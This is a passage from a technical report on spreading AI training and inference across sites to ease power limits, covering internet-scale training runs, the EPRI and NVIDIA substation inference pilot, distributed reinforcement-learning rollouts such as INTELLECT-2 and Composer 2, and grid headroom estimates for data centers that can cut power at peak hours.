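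The run took 40 days and processed 500 billion tokens on 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model ended up close to one trained centrally. This is good evidence that ordinary networks can support pipeline parallelism, at least for a model this small, although Mehboob and Zink call the method brittle over such links. But the run processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized cluster of H100s. Spreading a run over home connections therefore avoids the power limit at any single site but uses more of the power system's total supply.

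Epoch AI expects computing power, more than bandwidth, to hold back training over the internet. At the end of 2025, the largest active network had about 300 times less computing power than a frontier data center. Internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years, after the end of this decade. Epoch AI judges from earlier large networks that such growth could last three to six years. At its peak, the protein simulator Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about as much as a gigawatt AI site.

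### How far the tests are from frontier scale

The table compares some of these runs with Grok 4, counting six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's estimates for its 10 GW design imply that training Grok 4 took about 4.8 × 10^26 operations.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palanciyan and colleagues, two sites | 0.6 billion | 3.9 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 | 34 million times as many |
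| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times as many |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, longest 5-billion-parameter test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 16,000 times as many |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times as many |

Core Automation's model has 32 billion parameters, more than most of these, but DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Google's evidence that the method improves with scale is encouraging, but it comes from models at least a hundred times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

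Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW training run with 72 trillion parameters needs 6 petabits per second on each link, or about 120 fiber pairs. With this method, exchanging a twenty-fourth of the model after each step would take about 10 terabits per second at each site. That would fit in 13 channels of 800 gigabits per second, a fraction of one fiber pair.

But a large developer would save little money this way, since fiber is a small part of the cost. The earlier DiLoCo results suggest that splitting a run among eight sites reduces quality as much as losing a third of the computation. If that is still true, the developer would waste about $80 billion of the $240 billion spent on buildings and racks. Google found almost no such loss with its newer merging method, so the choice depends heavily on which result holds for much larger models. While this is uncertain, Meta's preference for methods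 that leave the training result unchanged makes sense.

The case for low-communication training is stronger where fiber would take too long to lay or spare power is intermittent. Meta needed more than a year to contract and build its first fiber links in Ohio, and longer routes need permission to cross more land. A site with an ordinary network connection could join a run much sooner, and could leave when its grid is short of power without stopping the others. Because the learners don't pause together, their dips in power use should also partly cancel out, so the run would strain a shared grid less than one that synchronizes all sites at once.

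## Small inference sites at substations: the EPRI and NVIDIA pilot

Low-communication training needs careful merging because the copies of the model drift apart as they train. During inference the copies don't change, so a developer can run them thousands of kilometers apart without synchronizing them. In February 2026, NVIDIA and EPRI, a nonprofit research institute for the electricity industry, announced a pilot that uses this flexibility to get power sooner. With two partners, they plan to build data centers of 5 to 20 MW beside electrical substations with spare capacity, and to send users' requests elsewhere when a substation runs short of capacity.

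### Why a served model can be copied

A developer copies a finished model's parameters to each site once, then again for each new version. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 is 671 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection. After that, the site receives only the text of each request and sends back only the text of each answer.

A program called a load balancer assigns each request to one replica, which generates the whole answer, so a failed site affects only the requests it was handling. Ben Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Latitude Media's *Will inference move to the edge* that a typical prompt probably runs on a single GPU, or perhaps eight in one machine.

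The largest models need more chips than that, but not many racks. Each 72-GPU rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-V3's parameters nearly 20 times over. The 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10 GW design would need about six racks at 8 bits per parameter, plus some memory for users' conversations.

Epoch AI puts power use at 196 kilowatts per rack, including cooling and other overheads. At that rate, a 20 MW site can power about 100 racks, or 7,300 GPUs, and a 5 MW site can power about 25 racks. So even the smallest site in the pilot could run many replicas of a model like DeepSeek-V3, or two or three replicas of Epoch AI's hypothetical giant model. Each replica has to fit on one site, but that takes only about 200 kilowatts for the smaller model and a little over 1 MW for the larger one.

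### How much delay a longer route adds

Suppose a request goes to a data center 4,800 km farther away, roughly the width of the United States. At 5 microseconds per kilometer, the trip there and back adds

2 × 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 48 milliseconds

A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, might take 100 seconds to respond. The detour adds about 0.05% to that time. The delay occurs only once because the answer's tokens stream back one after another without waiting for a reply from the user.

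Network delay adds up when a model repeatedly waits for results from far away. If an agent makes 200 calls to a database 4,800 km away and waits for each result before making the next call, the signals spend 9.6 seconds in transit. That is tolerable for a long coding task but annoying for a short question.

### What ties a request to a place

The conversation itself ties a request to a particular machine. As a model reads text, it computes lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and refers to them when it generates every later token. The replica keeps them in its memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 of these numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At 16 bits each, that comes to

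576 × 61 × 2 bytes ≈ 70 kilobytes per token

A coding agent that has read 100,000 tokens therefore has a cache of about 7 gigabytes, which would take nearly six seconds to cross a 10-gigabit link. The conversation's text is only about 400 kilobytes and crosses in under a millisecond, but the new replica then has to process all of it again. Google Cloud describes this repeated work as the bottleneck for requests with long contexts, such as those from coding agents. A load balancer that hands out requests in turn makes this worse because it doesn't track which GPU holds which cache.

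Sending each conversation back to the replica that holds its cache avoids reprocessing, but it can leave some replicas with long queues while others are idle. An operator has to balance reprocessing against queueing. An operator with many small sites can start new conversations at any of them and move an old one only when its site has to shut down. The user then waits once while the new site reprocesses the conversation and builds its own cache.

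The location of tools and data can also favor running inference in large data centers. Lee expects most inference requests to come from software, because people can type only so fast. If a company's email system or search engine already runs in a large data center, running the model there too avoids sending data back and forth.

Some applications need quick replies. Lee says search engine users came to expect an answer in around 100 milliseconds, and a 48-millisecond detour would take up about half of that. Chatbot users have since become used to waiting seconds, or tens of seconds. Robots and self-driving cars can't wait that long for a decision that affects safety. Applications that need quick replies favor small sites near the people they serve, but they also limit how far an operator can move the work when the nearest substation runs short of power.

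Laws and contracts may require some data to stay in a country or region. The European Union's data protection law, for example, restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the union. These limits matter less for the pilot, whose sites are all in the United States, than for a company that wants to move work between continents.

Small sites also make it harder to protect a model's weights (its learned parameters), because every site that serves the model holds a complete copy and a thief needs only one. *EV charging company plans to deploy 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in pods* (Tyson, 2026) describes an especially exposed case, in which the company wants to put up to 48 GPUs, worth roughly $2 million or more, in each pod at its roadside charging stations. Placing all 100,000 would take more than 2,000 pods, and Tyson wonders whether security at the stations will be good enough. Developers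 would probably keep their most valuable models at better-guarded sites and use places like these for smaller or openly available models.

### Google's test of routing between continents

Google already sells software that shares requests among distant data centers. It pools GPUs and Google's own chips from several regions and automatically reroutes requests when a cluster or region has problems, according to Google Cloud's *About multi-cluster Inference Gateway*. Lorica reports that the routing added less than 1% overhead in a Google demonstration across American and European clusters.

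This is good evidence that choosing a distant replica adds very little overhead. The evidence is weaker for a fleet of small sites, since a cluster of a few thousand GPUs has less room to absorb a burst of requests than one of Google's, and its operator may have to move conversations more often. Lorica also points out that the network and its operation still cost money even when routing overhead is low.

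### The plan for the pilot

EPRI announced the project on February 3, 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. EPRI finds locations with spare electrical capacity and fiber and will study how well the sites work. Prologis, which owns and develops warehouses, looks for land and buildings near substations and handles planning and permits. InfraPartners builds AI data centers largely in factories, which should shorten on-site construction. NVIDIA supplies the computing platform and introduces possible customers. Participating utilities assess how much power each location can deliver.

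In February, EPRI wanted at least five sites "in development" by the end of 2026, which might mean little more than a chosen location and a permit application. By May, the partners planned to build about 25 sites with five American utilities and to begin construction by the end of 2026, according to *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026), AI Nexus Daily's repost of an *IEEE Spectrum* article. The article doesn't name the utilities.

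None of the partners appears to have announced the start of construction by early December, so the pilot has not yet tested anything. Its main contribution so far is an estimate of the spare power at substations, which Ben Sooter, who directs this work at EPRI, puts at about 5 MW on average and 20 MW at most.

The range of 5 to 20 MW therefore runs from a typical site to the best ones. Twenty-five sites would use 500 MW if they were all the maximum size, but 125 MW if they were all average. The lower figure is about a tenth of what Colossus 2 needs at full load. Reaching a gigawatt would take 200 average sites.

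### How moving requests makes more power available

The pilot's sites could use more power than a utility could guarantee every hour of the year, because their operator can move the work for a few hours when other customers need the electricity.

Suppose a substation can deliver 30 MW. Its existing customers need 25 MW at the yearly peak, but rarely more than 20 MW. A data center that must run all the time can have only 5 MW, while one that can move its work elsewhere at the peak can have 10 MW. Sooter says that shifting work this way can double the total power available.

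NVIDIA and EPRI estimate that work will have to move only about 0.1% of the time, or roughly nine hours a year. This is plausible if each site is only slightly larger than what its substation can always spare. It is harder to reconcile with doubling the available power, since AI Nexus Daily describes grid peaks as lasting up to 200 hours a year. The 0.1% and doubling figures may apply to sites of different sizes. Pilot data on how often each site moves its work, and how large the site is relative to the spare capacity, could settle this.

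The sites that receive the work also need free chips. If one of 25 equal sites shuts down, the other 24 each have to take on about 4% more work. If each utility serves five sites and a heat wave closes all of one utility's sites, the other 20 each have to take on 25% more. To cover this completely, the operator would have to keep a fifth of all its chips free. For nine hours a year, it would be much cheaper to postpone less urgent jobs or send the overflow to a large campus.

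Sites spread among several utilities are less likely to run short of power at the same time, though spreading them doesn't help with a shortage across the whole power system. Marc Spieler, who runs NVIDIA's energy business, notes that the United States has 55,000 substations and that spare capacity of 5, 10 or 20 MW at each "adds up pretty fast". At 5 MW each, the total would be 275 GW.

Power plants and transmission lines couldn't deliver that much extra power at times of high demand. Data centers of 5 MW at about 15,000 substations, a little over a quarter of the total, would use all of the 76 GW of headroom that Epoch AI cites for loads that occasionally reduce their power use. Small sites can therefore avoid site limits, but a large enough fleet would reach the system limit.

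### What can go wrong at one substation

A national or regional estimate of spare power also doesn't guarantee that a particular substation has any. In *Integrating Data Centers at the Edge*, Garg, Long and colleagues used data for the San Francisco area to simulate a distribution feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighborhood. The transformer supplying the feeder is rated at 16 megavolt-amperes, so it can deliver at most 16 MW. The homes and businesses on the feeder needed about 11 MW at their yearly peak, leaving about 5 MW spare.

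The researchers then added a 10 MW AI data center running at 60% of its capacity and a 1 MW inference site running at 80%, which together use about 6.8 MW. The yearly peak moved from February 19 to March 15 and rose to 16.5 MW, about 3% over the transformer's rating. A utility planning for the worst case would have had to assume that both sites ran at full power during the old peak, for a total of about 22 MW.

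Garg and colleagues looked for ways to avoid a new transformer. Dimming lights and adjusting thermostats in nearby buildings cut the peak by 0.2 MW, to about 16.3 MW, still slightly above the transformer's rating. Also using the data centers' waste heat to warm the buildings raised the total savings to 4.4 MW if the buildings had ordinary electric heaters, or 1.6 MW if they had heat pumps that deliver three units of heat per unit of electricity. Either would keep the transformer within its limit.

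The heat plan depends on buildings that need heat when the data centers produce it. In the simulation, buildings could use only 23% of the heat the data centers offered, though a colder city might use more. The plan would also require pipes and equipment, and the researchers say the cost and construction time of heat networks are still uncertain.

The pilot's approach would be simpler here, at least for inference, because the operator would have to move only about 7% of the two sites' computing elsewhere to cut the peak by 0.5 MW. But a 5 MW site would have fit within the headroom without moving any computing, so the simulation mainly shows that 11 MW can be too much for a substation, even though it is small by AI standards.

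Lorica describes a second model, of a 25 MW data center near Houston. The local grid could easily supply it overnight, but in summer it had next to nothing left for it in the afternoon. If the site lost four hours on each of 90 summer days, it would have to move its work elsewhere for 360 hours a year, or about 4% of the time, which is 40 times the pilot's estimate. American users also send many of their requests in the afternoon, so the site would lose power when it was most useful. Rollout generation can run at any hour and might fit such a site better.

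These are models of two places, not records of actual overloads, but they show why EPRI's average of 5 MW is a weak guide to any one location. An operator needs to know how much power the substation has left at its own peak and how long that peak lasts.

Garg and colleagues warn that several small data centers can together use up the capacity of a feeder or substation, even if none would alone. The utility must then replace lines or transformers, which can take years. The first developer to connect gets the spare capacity, and later ones wait for construction. The pilot's speed advantage therefore depends on existing spare capacity, and it would shrink as more companies copied the idea.

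Existing capacity also affects other customers' bills. In a utility rate study cited by Lorica, adding a 500 MW customer lowered everyone else's rates by about 6% when the infrastructure was already there and raised them by about 3% when it wasn't.

### Rules that add small sites together

The pilot's sites would probably be exempt from the new federal duties for large loads, but also ineligible for any faster process designed for such loads. In its June order, the federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), suggested defining a large load as a new customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Each of the pilot's sites would be below 50 MW.

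Utilities often set lower thresholds in their own price plans. Lorica cites an analysis of 55 plans, half of which put the threshold for large customers at 25 MW or less. Such plans often require long contracts or minimum payments, which protect other customers if a data center closes early. A 20 MW site might face these terms with only some utilities.

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, now also has a rule against splitting a project on paper. It treats related facilities within one mile of each other as one when their combined demand reaches 50 MW. The rule would cover three related 20 MW data centers within that distance, but not two. Sites averaging 5 MW would reach the threshold only if ten were that close together.

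The rule should therefore have little effect on a fleet of scattered sites, since each would normally sit beside a different substation. It mainly stops a developer from presenting a 60 MW campus as three small customers. This is sensible, because three buildings on one feeder strain the local grid much as one large building would.

Local politics may favor small sites. Melissa Farney, who has marketed digital technologies for 20 years, argues in Data Center Frontier's *AI's Future Must Return to the Edge* that a small facility in an existing building attracts less opposition than a new campus. Several dozen places have adopted moratoriums or bans on data centers, some aimed only at the largest. But small sites may still need backup generators, air permits and noise controls, and Lorica asks whether they would solve these problems or spread them across more communities.

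Farney suggests that a region unable to supply a 200 MW campus might still support 50 sites of 200 kW each. Each site would hold about one modern rack, and together they would use 10 MW, a twentieth of the campus's power. Replacing the campus would take 1,000 such sites. Sites as large as the pilot's are much more practical for a company that needs a lot of inference.

### Why most inference stays on large campuses

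Companies still run most AI inference in large data centers, partly because of cost, even though the work can be split. Farney concedes that small sites often cost more per kilowatt to build. They also tend to use more electricity for cooling and other overheads. Lee gives Google's PUE as close to 1.1, compared with the 1.35 in Epoch AI's rack budget. At Google's PUE, 20 MW would power about 125 racks instead of 100.

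Staff costs also favor large sites. Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sick leave. Twenty-five sites would need 125 people for that one role, while a single campus with the same total number of racks could use a much smaller team. An operator could leave the small sites unattended and send someone when equipment fails, but then broken racks would stay idle longer.

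These costs are small compared with the value of opening sooner. Epoch AI's estimates for its 10 GW design work out to about $9 million per megawatt for buildings and $15 million for racks, so a 5 MW site would cost about $120 million. If its small size made the building cost 30% more, that would add $13.5 million. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of inference could bring in up to $100 billion a year, which would be up to about $1 million a day for this site after allowing for cooling and power losses. The extra cost would equal about two weeks of revenue. Even if the site earned only a tenth as much, it would equal less than five months of revenue, which is much shorter than many waits for grid power.

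A bigger reason is probably that developers need large campuses for training anyway, and the same chips can serve users between training runs or when a run needs only part of the site. A fleet of 5 MW sites can't be turned into one cluster for ordinary pretraining. A developer who is unsure how much training and inference it will do next year therefore has good reason to prefer a campus.

Large sites also let many customers share hardware. When requests from one group fall, chips can serve another group without moving data to a different site. A small site needs steady local demand or a router that keeps sending it work from elsewhere. Existing small data centers often can't take the work because their owners designed the power and cooling for ordinary processors.

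Developers also don't know which uses of AI will grow. Lee thinks companies will have little reason to build small sites if training stops growing and leaves GPUs free on the big campuses. He says the case for small sites would be stronger if AI companies began to compete on speed, since a company might then need GPUs near San Francisco even if it had plenty in Nebraska. Computing capacity at the largest campuses has kept growing quickly, so spare capacity from training doesn't look like the main obstacle to small sites.

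Lee guesses that in 2035 about 80% of inference could run outside large data centers, nearly all of it on sites below 100 MW and perhaps 1% on phones and other devices. He bases this on how websites store their most popular pages near users. The comparison is weak because delivering a copied web page takes almost no computing, while a model has to generate most answers from scratch. Lee doesn't claim much certainty, and his forecast excludes training, which he expects to stay on large campuses.

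Power may still push inference toward small sites. Shayle Kann, the host of the same Latitude Media interview, thinks it is probably easier today to find one 1 GW site near Dallas than ten 100 MW sites, but he expects this might change as the few gigawatt locations fill up. If a developer's campus is already full, moving 100 MW of inference from it to 20 average substations would also free 100 MW for training, which is much harder to move.

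## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning with rollouts generated at many sites

A developer can move inference off a large campus for reinforcement learning as well as for serving users. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of inference because the model has to generate many rollouts before it can learn from them. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rollouts from volunteers' machines. The coding tool company Cursor has since generated rollouts on two continents for a model more than 30 times that size.

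### How the loop works

One round of reinforcement learning has four parts:

1. Workers, each running a replica of the current model, generate rollouts for a set of tasks. This is ordinary inference.
2. A grader scores each rollout, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running a program's tests. This mostly uses ordinary processors and can also happen anywhere.
3. A trainer uses the scores to compute a gradient and update the model's weights. Its chips exchange data constantly, as in pretraining.
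4. The trainer sends the new weights to the workers.

Prime Intellect used GRPO, in which the workers attempt each problem 16 times and the trainer compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. The update makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the right attempts. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

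In the simplest version of the loop, the workers and the trainer take turns, so each waits for the other. Asynchronous reinforcement learning runs both at once, which keeps slow transfers between sites from stalling training, but the trainer then learns from a slightly outdated model's rollouts. Engineers measure this staleness in training steps.

### The INTELLECT-2 run

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe two weeks of training runs that started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The tasks were 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. Prime Intellect ran the trainer on a cluster it trusted, and volunteers supplied the workers. According to Prime Intellect's launch post, also titled *INTELLECT-2*, a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough to take part. Other volunteers brought full servers of H100s. Jaghouar and colleagues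 thank 18 contributors, so this was a small network by the standards of volunteer computing.

After each update, the trainer split the new weights into pieces and sent them to relay servers. Workers could start downloading the first pieces from the relays before the relays had received the last ones. The weights totaled 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach all the workers, a rate of about 590 megabits per second.

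Prime Intellect couldn't assume that strangers' machines would run the right model, so each worker recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. A trusted validator then ran the finished text through the real model and compared fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator can read all the tokens in parallel. The validator had to check only a random sample, because workers couldn't know which rollouts it would pick.

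Other checks covered simpler ways to cheat. A formula assigned the problems, so workers couldn't choose easy ones. The validator rejected answers that stopped suspiciously early and looked for signs that a smaller model had written the text. Workers that failed a check were removed and penalized. The checks on scores look weaker, because workers graded their own rollouts and the validator tested whether the reported values fell within set bounds. That wouldn't catch a worker that reported a wrong answer as right. A company that generates rollouts in its own data centers doesn't need these checks.

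The trainer used rollouts from weights that were two steps old. The reported times show why two steps were enough. In the main run, the weights took 14 minutes to arrive, and the workers needed another 29 minutes to produce a full batch of verified rollouts, for a total of 43. The trainer took about 21 minutes per step, so it finished two more steps in that time. In general,

staleness in steps ≈ (time to send weights + time to generate and check rollouts) / time per training step

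Before the run, the team tested delays of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its scores rose as fast as they did with no delay. The result is encouraging, but the model was small and its answers were at most about 2,000 tokens long.

### How much of the computing was inference

The workers used about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, or 82% of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues give this as a ratio of operations, but training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. So either the workers generated many tokens that the trainer never used, or the figure is based on the chips' rated speed rather than the operations they performed. Rated speed would be the better guide to power use.

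Discarded rollouts certainly account for some of inference's share of the compute. The trainer skipped every group of attempts that all got the same score, and the workers kept generating until they had a full batch of groups with mixed scores. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is 0.99^16, or 85%, so the workers have to try nearly seven such problems on average for each one the trainer can use. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore expect inference to take a growing share as tasks get harder.

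### What the model learned

Scores on the training tasks rose significantly, but the model improved only a little on public tests. It scored 78.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, and 67.8 on a programming test, compared with 66.1. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The team also tried to teach the model to think for a requested number of tokens, but it hardly learned to do this in the time available.

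Jaghouar and colleagues note that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room to improve. Kryś and colleagues cite later outside testing in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They couldn't tell whether this was caused by the distributed training or by flaws that affect reinforcement learning more widely. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that the reinforcement learning loop can run over the internet, though it does little to show that the resulting model is better.

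### INTELLECT-3 and the larger developers

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025). It started from a version of GLM-4.5-Air that had only been pretrained. GLM-4.5-Air is a Chinese open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. The trainer ran on 16 servers and the inference workers on 44, so inference used 73% of the GPUs. That share was smaller than in INTELLECT-2, although the tasks were harder and the rollouts longer.

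The model scored 88.0 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 82.0 for the version of GLM-4.5-Air that its developer had finished training. This is much better evidence that a model can learn well from stale rollouts, since the trainer accepted rollouts that spanned up to eight versions of the weights. The result doesn't show whether this works between distant sites, because all the servers shared one fast network.

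Cursor's Composer 2 tests both. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, and ran the training job across three GPU regions and four CPU regions. The inference company Fireworks AI generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Each cluster fetched new weights from shared cloud storage and needed no direct connection to the trainer. The training job survived several outages in inference and in the environments where the model works.

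Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Some of that gain came from extra pretraining on code rather than reinforcement learning. Still, the result shows that a developer can train a strong model of this size with workers an ocean apart.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also generates rollouts outside the trainer's data center. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies buy GPUs in batches, so the chips best suited to inference may not be where the trainer is. The software it describes, now in production, lets workers copy weights from one another, so a new version doesn't have to cross a slow link repeatedly. In a test between data centers, it cut workers' GPU idle time by a factor of up to 19.

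Cursor and ByteDance both spread out their work to use chips wherever the chips were, and neither gives a shortage of power as the reason. The same software would let a developer put chips wherever a grid has spare power.

### How much data crosses the network

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is a terabyte. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, sending it takes

8 × 10^12 bits / 10^11 bits per second = 80 seconds

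A billion tokens of rollouts, at four bytes each, take

3.2 × 10^10 bits / 10^11 bits per second = 0.32 seconds

A billion tokens is nearly four times the maximum that one INTELLECT-3 step could train on, so the rollout text is a trivial load.

In some training methods, workers send back more than the text. Small numerical differences may cause a mixture-of-experts model to use different experts on the trainer than on the worker, which adds noise to the learning. Cursor's workers therefore also report which experts were used for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer. For a model built like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 8 of 256 experts in each of 58 layers, that record takes 464 bytes per token. A billion tokens would then take 37 seconds to send instead of a third of a second. This is still manageable because workers can send their rollouts throughout the step as they finish.

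The 80 seconds is the time to send one copy of the weights. If 40 sites each fetched a copy over the trainer's one link, the transfers would take 53 minutes. Relay servers and copying between sites avoid this delay.

Developers can also send only the weights that have changed. Suppose a weight is 0.01 and each training step moves it by 0.000001 in the same direction. The 16-bit numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so the weight's 16-bit value changes only about once every 60 steps. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which the small movements add up, but in any one step the workers need new values for only about one such weight in 60.

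Measurements match this estimate. Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think* reports an average update of 20.3 gibibytes for a 1,024-gibibyte model, or just under 2%. Sending that over the 100-gigabit link takes less than two seconds. Fireworks sells this service, but independent results are similar. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports reducing a 14-gigabyte transfer to 140 megabytes without losing any information.

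*AuroraRL* (2026) used the idea to train models of 4 to 14 billion parameters across up to four regions in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Links between clouds in such a setup carry only 1 to 10 gigabits per second, but the system came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data center.

### What the split does to the power requirement

If rollouts take a share s of a job's total power P, the coupled part needs

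trainer power = (1 − s) × P

If a 1 GW job uses four fifths of its power for rollouts, the trainer needs 200 MW. At Epoch AI's figure of 196 kW per rack, that is about 1,000 racks, or 73,000 GPUs. The other 800 MW could go to 40 sites of 20 MW or, by EPRI's estimate, to 160 average substations. The trainer would fit under Dominion's cap of 300 MW per project.

The share varies between runs, and the published figures measure it differently. The table treats each figure as a share of power. Ye and colleagues' figure is the top of a range for systems in which rollouts and training take turns on the same GPUs.

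| Basis for the rollout share | Rollouts | Trainer's part of a 1 GW job | Largest job with a 1 GW trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senghaas and colleagues, number of GPUs | 73% | 267 MW | 3.75 GW |
| Example above | 80% | 200 MW | 5 GW |
| Jaghouar and colleagues, operations | 82% | 182 MW | 5.5 GW |
| Ye and colleagues, time | 90% | 100 MW | 10 GW |

The job draws the same total power wherever the rollout workers are, so the system limit still applies in full. Power for the workers is as easy to supply as power for other inference, unless the operator stops all the workers at once to install new weights.

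### Where the split stops working

Short rollouts are the hardest case for distant workers. If answers are so short that each training step takes only a minute, sending a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes over 13 minutes. The weights would be 13 steps old on arrival, well past INTELLECT-3's limit of eight versions. Sending only a 2% update would cut the delay to 16 seconds, so using distant workers for short rollouts depends heavily on updates staying small.

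Some methods don't allow stale weights at all. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes systems in which the trainer and all the workers stop until every worker has the new version, so the length of the wait depends on the slowest connection. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise in which the trainer sends weights straight to the workers' GPUs and each update delays the rollout steps in progress. That works much better for chips that share a fast network than for sites in different states.

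The trainer alone can also exceed the site limit in a very large job. At a rollout share of 80%, a 10 GW job has a 2 GW trainer, which is larger than any data center now operating. The developer would then have to link campuses, as Meta and Microsoft do, or let several trainers work separately and merge their results. The study that cut a 14-gigabyte transfer to 140 megabytes also proposes a way to reduce the traffic between trainers. The split also doesn't help with pretraining, which has to come first.

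Long agent tasks cause a different problem, because a coding agent needs a working computer in which to edit files and run tests. Cursor runs each agent in its own virtual machine and manages hundreds of thousands of these machines per cluster. The virtual machines probably use a modest amount of power. Prime Intellect aims to run 256 sandboxes per server, and at that density 200,000 would need about 800 servers. Cursor's machines do more, so they would need more servers.

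Task length matters more. *WeightBridge* (2026) notes that outside services and test environments account for most of the time agents take, and that this time varies widely, so making every worker wait for the slowest wastes a lot of time. INTELLECT-3's steps lasted about 25 minutes, so a task longer than about 3 hours and 20 minutes would span more than eight versions of the weights, and the trainer would discard its rollout. Developers who want to train agents on day-long tasks will need slower updates or methods that tolerate much older rollouts. Cursor loads new weights during a rollout, so the later part comes from newer weights, but the beginning is as old as before.

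Rollouts also lose value before they reach a cutoff. INTELLECT-3's trainer weights each token by the probability that the current model would write it, divided by the probability that the worker's model would have. If that probability has risen from 10% to 30%, the token gets a weight of 3. If it has fallen from 10% to 4%, the weight is 0.4, and the trainer ignores the token because it drops any with a weight below 0.5 or above 5. The electricity used to generate an ignored token is mostly wasted.

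Discarding some rollouts is worthwhile, because each step took more than twice as long when Senghaas and colleagues made the workers finish their rollouts before taking new weights. But the waste adds to the load on the power system. If the trainer had to discard a fifth of the rollouts in the 1 GW example, the workers would need 1,000 MW instead of 800 MW to produce as many useful ones. The job would then draw 1.2 GW in total, though its largest site would still need only 200 MW.

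## Grid headroom for data centers that can turn down at peak hours

Generating rollouts at many sites lets a developer use spare power wherever it exists. Grids also have more spare power at some times than at others, and a data center can use that power if it cuts back during the few hours when other customers need the most power. Pretraining can cut back more easily than much of inference, because no user is waiting for an answer.

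### Why a grid has room most of the year

Utilities build power plants and lines for the hour of highest demand, which may come on one hot afternoon or cold morning a year. Much of that equipment is idle the rest of the time. The load factor measures how evenly customers use a grid:

load factor = average demand / peak demand

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) calculated average demand as a share of peak demand for 22 American grid regions. The share ranged from 43% to 61% and averaged 53%. At 53%, a grid with a peak of 100 GW supplies about 53 GW on average.

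### How Duke University counted 76 GW

Norris's team, at Duke University, wanted to know how much new load the country could add without exceeding the peaks its grids already handle. The 22 regions cover 95% of national peak demand. For each region, the researchers took the highest summer and winter demand between 2016 and 2024 as the most the grid could serve in that season. They then added a constant new load to every hour of those nine years. In each hour, the new load has to give up

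cut = max(0, D + L − T)

where D is the existing demand, L the new load and T the ceiling for the season. With a ceiling of 100 GW and a new load of 10 GW, an hour with 85 GW of existing demand needs no cut. An hour with 97 GW needs a cut of 7 GW, which leaves the new load with 3. Dividing a year's cuts by the energy the new load could have used gives the curtailment rate, and the researchers raised L until the average rate reached a chosen limit.

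| Curtailment limit | New load | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The limits are shares of the new load's annual energy, not of the year's hours. At 0.25%, the new load loses as much energy as it would in a 22-hour shutdown, but the cuts are spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the load.

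Increasing the connected data center load from 76 to 98 GW adds about 2,600 gigawatt-hours of cuts. If the last 22 GW to connect took all of those cuts, those data centers would lose 1.4% of their energy, more than five times the rate for the first 76 GW.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method's largest omission is transmission. It treats each region as a single point, so a data center could stay under the regional peak and still overload the line that feeds it. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result a first-order estimate. The United States has also added high-voltage lines slowly, about 350 miles a year from 2020 to 2023 compared with 1,700 a year from 2010 to 2014, according to *EPRI's Headroom Framework* (Manjuré 2026).

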